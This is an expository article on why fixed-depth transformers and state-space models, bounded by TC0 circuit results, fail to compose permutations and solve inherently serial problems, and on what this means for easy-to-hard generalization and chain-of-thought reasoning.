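# Why models of fixed depth fail on harder problems, and what added reasoning steps change

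## Serial computation, circuits and two meanings of a harder problem

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers produced by the layer below it, and the last layer gives the output. The number of layers is the network's depth. In most language models the designers fix the depth before training begins, so a model with 40 layers uses the same 40 layers to add two digits as to work through a long chain of deductions. Many problems, however, need more steps in sequence as they get harder. Both the theory of computation and machine learning are needed to determine whether a fixed-depth model can solve the harder cases after learning from easier ones. This involves three questions that people often confuse: whether any setting of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) solves the hard cases, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the limit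 on depth matters at the sizes that occur in practice.

### Training on easy problems

Easy-to-hard generalization means solving harder instances of a problem after training only on easier ones. Researchers care about it largely because, if it worked reliably, nobody would have to label the hard problems. Training a model on a question requires someone to supply the right answer or judge the model's answer, and people do both less reliably as questions get harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that PhD students and PhD holders get as many as 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong.

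Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, connect this to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They propose that people supervise a strong model on easy tasks, where human judgement is good, and rely on that training to transfer to tasks beyond human ability. Weak-to-strong generalization is a different setting, in which an unreliable supervisor labels the hard tasks themselves, sometimes wrongly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider AI agents that carry out safety research, much of which people judge badly. They name two candidate ways to train such agents: improve the human judgement, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can check, or train on easier tasks and rely on generalization. Anyone who relies on generalization has to predict whether it will happen,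 because people cannot grade the hard tasks. A proof that transfer is impossible in some class of cases would settle part of that prediction.

Experiments have given mixed results on how well language models trained at one level of difficulty do at another. Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data instead. Their score is (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised), where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data or on nothing. It usually fell between 70% and 100%, on questions that ranged from third-grade science to college-level courses. They suspect that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has. If so, it remains open whether a model can acquire a new ability this way. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging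 results. The team ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of models had answered them, split each ranking into ten bins, trained on one bin and tested on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap widened, sometimes until the model did worse than before training.

### What happens in a forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how one runs. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In each layer, attention first takes a weighted average for each position, over the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. A small feed-forward network then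 transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

One such run through all the layers is a forward pass. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a text of 10,000 tokens passes through no more layers than a text of ten. The layers must run in order, because layer 2 needs the finished vectors from layer 1. A transformer therefore does many computations in parallel but only a few in sequence. Increasing its width, chiefly the size of the vectors, lets it compute more in parallel within each layer but does not add sequential steps.

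Suppose an intermediate result first appears at layer 30 of 40. Later positions can use it through attention, but only from layer 31 on, so ten layers remain to build on it. The model can carry information back to the early layers by outputting a token, which it appends to the text and processes in the next forward pass from layer 1, with all 40 layers ahead. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) identifies this as the only route from a late layer back to an early one in a standard transformer. A chain of thought consists of intermediate tokens that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the intuition that depth limits the number of serial computations when a model answers at once,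 and that *T* intermediate tokens raise the number to *T*.

### Circuits and their classes

Theorists make "a short chain of work in sequence" precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the values on its incoming wires, and one gate gives the output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor per gate, depth is also the running time, because gates on the same level can work simultaneously.

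The serial depth of a function is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, so it is a property of the problem rather than of any one program for solving it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the definition must also cap the circuit's size, because a giant table listing the answer to every possible input computes any function in little depth. The usual cap is polynomial, meaning at most *n*ᵏ gates for inputs of *n* bits, with *k* fixed. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a solution to a problem is a family of circuits, one for each length. Complexity classes describe how the size and depth of these circuits grow with input length.

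A circuit's depth depends on how many inputs each gate can take. If each operation takes two inputs, adding *n* numbers requires a tree with log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. It has three layers, but its depth is 9 when counted in two-input operations. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function (2). The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four products, and an activation function (4). The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition (3). A gate that takes any number of inputs would do each of those sums in one step.

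Six classes recur in the literature on transformers. The definitions below follow Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Sample problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Do all the a's in a string come before all the b's? |
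| TC⁰ | The same, with majority gates added, so that the circuit can count | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC¹ | Polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log *n* | What single shuffle equals a sequence of shuffles of five objects? |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only as log *n* | Does a path join two points in a network of two-way roads? |
| NL | The same memory, but the machine may guess, and one lucky run is enough | Does a path lead from one point to another along one-way roads? |
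| P | A computer whose running time is polynomial in *n* | What does a given circuit output on given input bits? |

Each class contains the one before it: AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P. The inclusion of NC¹ in L assumes that a simple procedure generates the circuits, a condition called uniformity. The first inclusion is strict because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority. Nobody has proved that any of the other inclusions is strict, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026) note that even TC⁰ = P remains possible.

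The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 have not changed this. One of the October results listed in Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) is a proof that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory, which leaves the chain above as it was. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is therefore still a conjecture, though a widely believed one. Strobl and colleagues cite an unconditional 1999 proof that the permanent of a matrix lies outside TC⁰. But computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, so that proof does not show that any problem a laptop solves quickly lies outside TC⁰.

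### Composing shuffles

Permutation composition is such a problem, and it is the standard test case for depth. The task is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as a sequence of shuffles. A shuffle of five objects can be written as five digits, where the first digit gives the old position of the object now in first place, and so on. The shuffle 21345 swaps the first two objects, and 13245 swaps the second and third. Applied in that order, they turn ABCDE into BACDE and then into BCADE. The single shuffle 23145 gives the same result. Here, an easy instance has 5 shuffles and a hard one has 200.

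The obvious method keeps track of the current order and applies one shuffle at a time, which takes 200 steps for the hard instance. Each step is simple because five objects have only 120 possible orders. Many helpers working in parallel can finish sooner. Shuffles are associative, so they can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. One helper can combine shuffles 1 and 2 while another combines 3 and 4, and so on. The first round leaves 100 shuffles, and seven more rounds leave 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. The easy instance takes 3 rounds, and a million shuffles would take only 20. The total work hardly changes (199 combinations for the hard instance), but the longest chain of dependent steps falls from 200 to 8. For *n* shuffles, the length of this chain is log₂ *n*, rounded up, which is why the problem lies in NC¹.

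The order of the shuffles matters: 13245 followed by 21345 gives 31245, but the reverse order gives 23145. If order didn't matter, a constant number of rounds would be enough, because majority gates can count how often each shuffle occurs. Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing shuffles of five objects is complete for NC¹, meaning that very shallow circuits can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it. A constant-depth solution with majority gates would therefore collapse NC¹ into TC⁰. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this completeness result holds. The shuffles of four or fewer objects form a solvable group, and constant-depth shortcuts exist for solvable groups, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work. Some papers use only the group A₅, the 60 shuffles of five objects that consist of an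 even number of swaps, which is just as hard as the full group S₅.

The shuffles represent many tasks in which a state changes event by event. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, mention following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and executing code. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies the shuffle problem because, by completeness, any state-tracking task in NC¹ can be expressed as one. Completeness is also relevant to regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. NC¹ contains all of them, but whether TC⁰ does is an open question, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025).

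Circuit evaluation, the task of finding a circuit's output from its description and input bits, looks similar but seems harder to shorten. Going level by level through a circuit with 200 levels takes 200 steps. Combining neighbouring levels in pairs would require a compact record of what two levels do together, made before knowing which bits will enter them. For shuffles that record is five digits, but for levels with 100 wires, a table of the joint effect has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Nobody has found a way around this, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists. Circuit evaluation is complete for P, so polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth (depth bounded by a power of log *n*) for it would yield such circuits for every problem in P.

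Li and colleagues call both permutation composition and circuit evaluation inherently serial, but the claim is stronger for circuit evaluation. Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth are believed to be unable to compose permutations, though logarithmic depth is enough. For circuit evaluation, even polylogarithmic depth is believed to be insufficient at polynomial size. A model whose number of layers grew logarithmically with input length could therefore compose permutations but would still be expected to fail at circuit evaluation.

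### Larger inputs and longer chains

Going from 5 shuffles to 200 makes the problem harder in two ways, because the input becomes 40 times as long and the chain of steps also grows. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, argue that experiments have to separate the two. They build series of tasks in which the input size stays fixed and only the number of rounds grows. In one series, the task is to find which nodes of a 16-node graph can be reached from a starting point. The search has to go 2 edges deep in the easiest graphs and 12 in the hardest. In another, the task is to add pairs of 32-bit numbers, and the longest run of carries grows from 2 to 28.

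This distinction matters when we interpret a failure. A model that composes 5 shuffles but fails on 200 may lack serial depth. It may also have learned an operation that works only at positions that appeared in training, or its attention may spread too thin over a long input. Only the lack of depth concerns the number of layers, and we cannot distinguish the three causes just by testing longer inputs.

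In tests of a fixed size, the number of rounds one algorithm needs is not the same as the serial depth of the problem. In a graph of 16 nodes, searching outward one edge at a time takes 12 rounds to reach a node 12 edges away. Computing all pairs of nodes that lie within 2 edges of each other, then within 4, 8 and 16, takes 4 rounds, but requires storing 256 yes-or-no values per round instead of 16. So a model that handles distance 12 in few layers has not necessarily memorized anything. Complexity classes don't determine the depth needed for 16 nodes alone, because they describe growth with *n*, and for any fixed *n* a large enough table solves the problem in constant depth. At a fixed size, the useful question is how many layers are needed at a given width.

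Much of what people call difficulty has other sources, such as confusing wording or the need for rare knowledge. Kordi and colleagues compared the number of reasoning steps in a solution with how hard the problem was for language models. The correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and −0.08 on MATH (competition problems). Good transfer from easy to hard exam questions is therefore weak evidence about depth, because the hard questions may not require longer chains of computation.

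### The core argument

Training on easy instances cannot transfer to all the hard ones if no model of the same depth can solve them all. Let *f* be the function that gives the right answer to every instance, *H* the set of hard instances, and *F*(*d*) the class of all functions that models of depth *d* can compute under any setting of their weights. Suppose that no function in *F*(*d*) agrees with *f* on all of *H*. Any training method ends with some setting of the weights, and hence with a function in *F*(*d*) that gives a wrong answer somewhere in *H*. More easy data, cleaner labels, a better optimizer or a built-in preference for simple solutions can change only which function in *F*(*d*) training selects, so the model will still get at least one hard instance wrong.

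A toy case shows the form of the argument, though its limit is not one of depth. The model in this case can register only how often each shuffle occurs in a sequence, not the order. It can be perfect on sequences of one shuffle, but it must give the same answer to "21345, then 13245" as to "13245, then 21345", and the right answers differ. Flawless data on single shuffles cannot fix this, and no test on single shuffles, however large, would reveal the problem.

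A guarantee of one wrong answer in *H* is weak, and a claim about accuracy needs a stronger premise. If every function in *F*(*d*) disagrees with *f* on at least a share ε of the hard instances, no training method can achieve an accuracy above 1 − ε on them. In the toy case, no model can exceed 50% on a test that contains the two orders equally often. Many results about circuits concern only the worst case, so they don't rule out a model that is right on nearly all the hard instances anybody tries.

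Later proofs place fixed-depth transformers in TC⁰, under stated assumptions about numerical precision. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such model composes shuffles correctly at every length. This does not establish the length at which a given model must fail. It could be 200 shuffles, or it could be longer than any input people will ever supply, since 20 rounds of pairing are enough for a million shuffles. Membership in TC⁰ also depends on how the model runs. A model that can write intermediate tokens or repeat its layers computes functions from a different and possibly larger class.

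The converse of the argument does not hold, because a model can fail on hard instances even when *F*(*d*) contains a function that is right on all of them. The class usually also contains many functions that fit the easy data equally well but fail on harder instances, and nothing guarantees that training selects the right one. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity, the existence of a suitable setting of the weights, a prerequisite for trainability. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained transformers on a composition problem that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, and the models still needed more layers for longer sequences. One explanation they offer is that the constant-depth solution exists but is difficult to learn. Failure on hard instances therefore does not show whether *F*(*d*) lacks a solution or training did not find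 it.

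## Proofs that a fixed number of layers is not enough

Proofs that fixed depth is not enough combine an upper bound with a hardness result. The upper bound is that a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate each layer of a transformer, and therefore any fixed stack of layers, so anything the model computes in one forward pass is in TC⁰. The hardness result is that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve certain problems, usually assuming that TC⁰ differs from some larger class. Theorists have proved the upper bound under several sets of assumptions, so most of the uncertainty is in the conjectures behind the hardness results.

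### A circuit for one layer

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the version of the upper bound that much later work builds on. They assume that the vector at each position takes up at most *c* log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens, with *c* fixed. A vector can then identify a few other positions but cannot hold the whole text. The assumption is mild for a model of fixed width, because real models use 16 or 32 bits for each entry of the vector and log₂ *n* is only about 20 for a text of a million tokens.

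Most operations in a layer involve only one or two positions and take O(log *n*) bits as input. These include the inner product of two vectors, the exponential in the softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights), division, the feed-forward network and the rounding of results. Any function of so few bits can be computed by a circuit of depth 3 that works as a lookup table. NOT gates negate the input bits, an AND gate for each possible input outputs 1 only on that input, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates for all inputs on which that bit should be 1. An input of *c* log₂ *n* bits has *n*ᶜ possible values, so the table has polynomial size (a million rows when *c* = 2 and *n* = 1,000). Because the construction works for any such function, a cleverer activation function or a substitute for softmax would not remove the bound.

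A table cannot handle the sum over positions, because attention averages up to *n* vectors and a table with all of them as input would have more than 2ⁿ rows. The circuit has to count instead. To add *n* whole numbers, each below *n*ᶜ, it connects each bit worth 2ᵏ to a threshold gate by 2ᵏ wires, so that the number of wires carrying a 1 equals the sum. It has one such gate for every possible total *T*, and the gate for *T* outputs 1 if at least *T* of its wires carry a 1. The sum is the value of *T* at which the gate for *T* outputs 1 and the gate for *T* + 1 outputs 0. A few more levels of ordinary gates convert that value to binary. The circuit has polynomially many gates and wires, and its depth does not depend on *n*.

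Merrill and Sabharwal combine these pieces. The attention output at position *i* is Σⱼ (*s*ᵢⱼ / *Z*ᵢ) *h*ⱼ, where *h*ⱼ is the vector at position *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the unnormalized weight that position *i* gives it, and *Z*ᵢ is the sum of those weights. Let *D* be the depth of the circuit for a sum.

1. Tables compute all the weights *s*ᵢⱼ at once (depth 3).
2. A sum gives *Z*ᵢ (depth *D*).
3. Tables compute every term (*s*ᵢⱼ / *Z*ᵢ) *h*ⱼ (depth 3).
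4. A second sum adds the terms (depth *D*).
5. A table applies the feed-forward network and whatever else the layer does at a single position (depth 3).

One layer therefore has a circuit depth of 9 + 2*D*, and *d* layers have a depth of 3 + (9 + 2*D*)*d*, where the extra 3 is for turning tokens into vectors. If *D* were 5, a transformer with 40 layers would have a circuit of depth 763 whether the text had ten tokens or ten million, though the longer text would need more gates.

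Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because the models process all positions in parallel, but this also limits them to shallow computation. The two researchers expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits. They also mention that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the set of functions that training can select, though they have no evidence for it.

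The circuits also have to be uniform. Otherwise, the circuit for length *n* could have the answer to an uncomputable question about *n* built into it, such as whether program number *n* ever halts. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a single program with O(log *n*) memory can print the circuit for every length, since the transformer uses the same weights at every length. Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), tightens this to log-time uniformity, under which a program can answer any question about the circuit's wiring in time proportional to log *n*. A sentence of first-order logic, extended with a quantifier for "most positions", can therefore describe anything such a transformer recognizes.

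### What happens when the precision changes

The circuit for sums adds exactly and rounds once at the end. Computers usually round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds back to 10, so adding 0.4 to 10 three times gives 10. Adding the three small numbers first gives 1.2, and 10 + 1.2 rounds to 11. Li and colleagues point out that the earlier TC⁰ proofs do not cover rounding after every addition, and prove two bounds that do.

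Their first bound is for constant precision, where each number has the same number of bits however long the text is. Transformers of fixed depth are then in AC⁰, which is strictly smaller than TC⁰, even if their width grows polynomially with *n*. The proof treats summation as a machine whose state is the running total. At constant precision, the machine has a fixed number of states. Rounded addition also preserves order: if *x* ≥ *x*′, then *x* + *y* after rounding is at least *x*′ + *y* after rounding. If the machine reads the same block of numbers repeatedly, its total can therefore only move in one direction until it settles, and never cycles. A machine that never cycles cannot count modulo 2 or any larger number, and classical automata theory places such machines in AC⁰. A transformer of this kind therefore cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) at every length.

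The other bound is for fixed-point numbers, whose binary point never moves, with O(log *n*) bits. It is also TC⁰, even with rounding after each addition. Li and colleagues leave open whether TC⁰ still suffices for floating-point numbers, which carry an exponent, at logarithmic precision. They also do not address tree-shaped summation.

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that even much higher precision does not take a transformer beyond what threshold circuits of constant depth can compute. These circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and can multiply *n* of them together. To compute an exponential, Chiang writes *x* as *k* log 2 + *r*, with *r* between 0 and log 2, so that eˣ = 2ᵏeʳ. The circuit computes the terms of the Taylor series for eʳ in parallel and adds them up. To sum floating-point numbers, it groups them by size into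 blocks and adds each block exactly. The blocks are so far apart in size that the largest one determines the answer, except that the sign of the next block's sum may decide which way to round.

Exact softmax produces irrational numbers, which no circuit can store exactly. Chiang therefore also bounds the error of the final output without assuming a particular number format. If every score is off by at most a small δ, the attention weights are off by at most 16δ. A sum over *n* positions multiplies an error by at most *n*. The error grows by a polynomial factor over a fixed number of layers, so a TC⁰ circuit that starts with polynomially many bits can approximate the output to within 2 to the power −*n*ᵏ, for any fixed *k*. An exact softmax transformer could compute something outside TC⁰ only if its outputs for "yes" and "no" were closer together than every such bound, and no physical computer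 could detect a difference that small.

| Result | Attention | Numbers | Uniformity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Softmax or any other weighting | O(log *n*) bits per vector; sums rounded once | Log-space, later log-time | TC⁰ |
| Li and colleagues, constant precision | Softmax | Fixed number of bits; rounding after each addition | None: a different model for each length | AC⁰ |
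| Li and colleagues, fixed-point | Softmax | O(log *n*) bits, no exponent; rounding after each addition | None | TC⁰ |
| Chiang, exact | Average-hard | Exact fractions; no layer normalization | Log-time | TC⁰ |
| Chiang, high precision | Softmax | Polynomially many bits; sums rounded once | Log-time | TC⁰ |
| Chiang, bounded error | Softmax | Any format; limit on the final error | Log-time | TC⁰ |

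Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the class shrinks to AC⁰ if each position instead attends to exactly one other. For a deployed model with 16-bit numbers, the AC⁰ bound holds in the limit of very long texts. At the lengths people use, 16 bits can still represent fairly large counts, so TC⁰ is probably the better description.

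### Barrington's theorem

Shuffles of five objects are hard for TC⁰ because a sequence of them can imitate any circuit of logarithmic depth. Barrington's construction starts with a single AND gate. Take the shuffles 23451 and 31524, whose inverses are 51234 and 24153. For two input bits *x* and *y*, write down four instructions:

1. Apply 23451 if *x* = 1.
2. Apply 31524 if *y* = 1.
3. Apply 51234 if *x* = 1.
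4. Apply 24153 if *y* = 1.

If *x* = 0, only the two instructions for *y* take effect, and they cancel. If *y* = 0, the two for *x* cancel. If both bits are 1, ABCDE becomes DAECB, because another shuffle comes between each shuffle and its inverse. The objects end up out of order exactly when *x* AND *y* is true.

The combined shuffle, 41532, moves an object through all five places before returning it to the start, and so do the four shuffles it came from. Relabelling the places turns any shuffle of this type into any other, so the pattern can be nested, with whole sequences replacing *x* and *y*. A NOT gate needs only one extra shuffle, which merges with the last in the sequence, and AND and NOT together give OR. Each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth *k* log₂ *n* becomes at most *n*²ᵏ shuffles, which is polynomial. The construction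 fails with four or fewer objects because the pattern always restores the original order after a few levels of nesting.

By the upper bound, if a fixed-depth transformer composed shuffles correctly at every length, NC¹ would equal TC⁰. If the two classes differ, every fixed-depth transformer must fail at infinitely many lengths, because a lookup table could correct failures at finitely many. Even the simplest yes-or-no version, deciding whether the shuffles together leave everything in place, is this hard, and *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) states the theorem for that version.

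The conjecture needed for the proof depends on whether one set of weights must serve all input lengths. If it must, it is enough to assume that uniform TC⁰ differs from NC¹. Li and colleagues allow a new, wider model for each length, so they must assume that even non-uniform TC⁰ circuits cannot solve some problems in NC¹.

### Other problems beyond TC⁰

The same reasoning applies to any problem that is complete for a class larger than TC⁰. Chiang's example is evaluating Boolean formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is NC¹-complete. Chiang also points out that every regular language is either NC¹-complete or in ACC⁰, the class that extends AC⁰ with gates that count modulo a fixed number. Average-hard transformers with suitable position encodings recognize all the regular languages in ACC⁰, and none of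 the NC¹-complete ones unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

A task's difficulty can depend on its notation. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal translate shuffles into chess. They place five black pieces on the back rank and swap two of them with a fixed series of 12 moves, six of which are idle moves by White. Following a game is therefore NC¹-complete when the notation gives only each move's starting and target squares. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

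| Problem | Complete for | What excludes it from TC⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Compose shuffles of five objects; evaluate a Boolean formula | NC¹ | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ (conjecture) |
| Decide whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way roads | L | TC⁰ ≠ L (conjecture) |
| Evaluate a circuit; decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent (Horn satisfiability) | P | TC⁰ ≠ P (conjecture) |
| Decide whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true (SAT) | NP | TC⁰ ≠ NP (conjecture) |
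| Compute the permanent of a matrix | #P, the counting version of NP | Proved for log-time-uniform TC⁰ |
| Decide whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal (planning) | PSPACE, polynomial memory | Proved for uniform TC⁰ |

The conjectures become safer further down the table. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ implies the three conjectures below it, but any of those could hold even if TC⁰ = NC¹. The limit on circuit evaluation is therefore more certain than the limit on shuffles. The last two rows need no conjecture. The result for the permanent applies to transformers because of the tightening to log-time uniformity, and the result for planning follows from the theorem that logarithmic memory is weaker than polynomial memory. No fast exact algorithm is known for either problem.

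Such a table may also omit a task that looks sequential. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how a student's mastery of prerequisites propagates up a deep hierarchy of concepts, and leaves open whether general TC⁰ circuits can compute the result.

### State-space models

State-space models seem to avoid the problem, because they read a text one token at a time and update a running state, as older recurrent networks do. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that two leading designs, S4 and Mamba, are nevertheless in TC⁰. In each layer the state *h*ᵢ after token *i* is *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the input and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices. Since the update is linear, one can multiply it out:

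*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*A*ᵢ *A*ᵢ₋₁ ⋯ *A*ⱼ₊₁) *B*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Multiplying out a chain of *n* updates gives a sum of matrix products. Threshold circuits can compute the sum, so the whole chain is in TC⁰ if the products are. In S4 the matrix is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix, which TC⁰ circuits can compute. In Mamba the matrix varies with the input but is diagonal, so each matrix product reduces to separate products of ordinary numbers, which are also in TC⁰. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas composing shuffles is hard because their order matters. The proof extends to matrices that become diagonal under one shared change of coordinates. Like the transformer result, it assumes O(log *n*) bits of precision. It also assumes that multiplying out the updates gives the same answer as running them one by one, although rounding can make the answers differ.

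If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, either of two changes takes a model out of this class. The first applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which gives a classical recurrent neural network (RNN). The second keeps the update linear but uses a full matrix *A*ᵢ and makes it depend on the input. Such a layer can set *A*ᵢ to the matrix that performs the *i*-th shuffle, so its state tracks the objects exactly. One layer of either kind can recognize any regular language. Adding a nonlinearity only between layers, as in Mamba, does not take a model out of the class.

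In experiments on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects, single-layer versions of both designs learned the task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as the sequences grew longer.

The extra power slows training, because no general method is known for running a nonlinear recurrence in parallel. Products of full matrices can still be computed in logarithmic depth by grouping them in pairs, as the shuffles were. An architecture can therefore go beyond TC⁰ and stay highly parallel if its depth in operations grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal warn that long matrix products may make gradients vanish or explode, and leave open whether such models are practical at the scale of large language models.

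### How firm the conjectures are

As of December 2026, nobody has published a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ or that they are equal. Most papers on transformers assume they differ, but specialists are more divided than this suggests. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams put the chance that they are equal at about 50%.

Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak. The best one listed in *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems that was current in August 2026, is that a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs at least *n* to the power 1 + *c*⁻ᵈ wires to compute parity, with *c* ≈ 2.41. At depth 5 that is roughly *n*¹·⁰¹², barely more than one wire per input bit. Only slightly stronger bounds are needed to prove that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. It would be enough to show that for every *c* > 1, some NC¹-complete problem needs at least *n* to the power 1 + *c*⁻ᵈ wires at all large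 depths. One obstacle is the natural-proofs barrier. Most familiar ways of proving lower bounds would supply an efficient test that tells functions computed by TC⁰ circuits from random ones, but under standard cryptographic assumptions some of those functions look random to any efficient test. According to a companion entry, *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, a satisfiability algorithm for depth-3 threshold circuits only modestly faster than exhaustive search would prove that non-uniform TC⁰ does not contain NQP, a class even larger than NP. No such algorithm was known for circuits of unrestricted polynomial size.

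The AI-written proofs of late 2026 include the first superlinear lower bound for general Boolean circuits, which is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a related kind of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits. The number of two-input gates a circuit needs to solve the problem on *n*-bit inputs grows at least as fast as *n*(log *n*)^η, for some η > 0. This is a landmark for circuit size, but it has no direct bearing on depth. A constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of words at once, so element distinctness is in AC⁰ and cannot separate TC⁰ from anything larger. As noted earlier, VP ≠ VNP does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹ either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026),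 an index of the October results, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns TC⁰ and NC¹.

The pace of these results still makes the question look less likely to stay open than it did a year ago. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post written the day after several of them appeared, feels that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Such a proof would settle the SAT row in the table above, because TC⁰ is contained in P. It would not settle the rows for shuffles, graph connectivity or circuit evaluation.

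Another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that a standard form of SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's models proved it false in October, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. None of the bounds in this section relies on it, but some other conditional results about transformers assume either this hypothesis or a stronger one that implies it, so they now rest on a false assumption. These include proofs that exact attention takes nearly quadratic time.

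If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, constant-depth circuits could compose shuffles. Li and colleagues prove that transformers with O(log *n*) bits of precision and polynomial width can compute everything in non-uniform TC⁰, so some family of fixed-depth transformers could then compose shuffles at every length. By Barrington's construction, one fixed circuit depth would suffice for all of NC¹, including every regular language. That depth might still be large, the width might be impractical, and training might not find the weights. Fixed-depth transformers would still be unable to solve circuit evaluation unless TC⁰ also contained all of P.

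Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to probe whether a problem is in TC⁰. If a trained model generalized perfectly from easy instances to harder ones, that would hint that the problem is in TC⁰, but only weakly, because any experiment can test inputs only up to some finite length.

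## Parity: a shallow solution exists, but training seldom finds it

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is serial, reading the string from left to right and flipping its answer at every 1. Parity is also the smallest case of composing shuffles, in which each 1 swaps two objects and each 0 leaves them in place. Two layers are enough for a transformer whose precision grows with log *n* to compute parity at every length, but training seldom finds the weights that do it. Transformers that learn parity on short strings usually fail on longer ones. For transformers with this precision, that failure is not an example of the depth limit, though people often cite it as one.

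### Circuits that cannot count

In the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity. The reason is easy to see in a depth-2 circuit that takes the OR of many AND gates. If an AND gate ignored one bit, it would output 1 on two strings that differ only in that bit and so have opposite parities. Each AND gate must therefore check all *n* bits, which means it recognizes only one string. The circuit needs a gate for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings with an odd number of 1s, or about 537 million gates for 30 bits.

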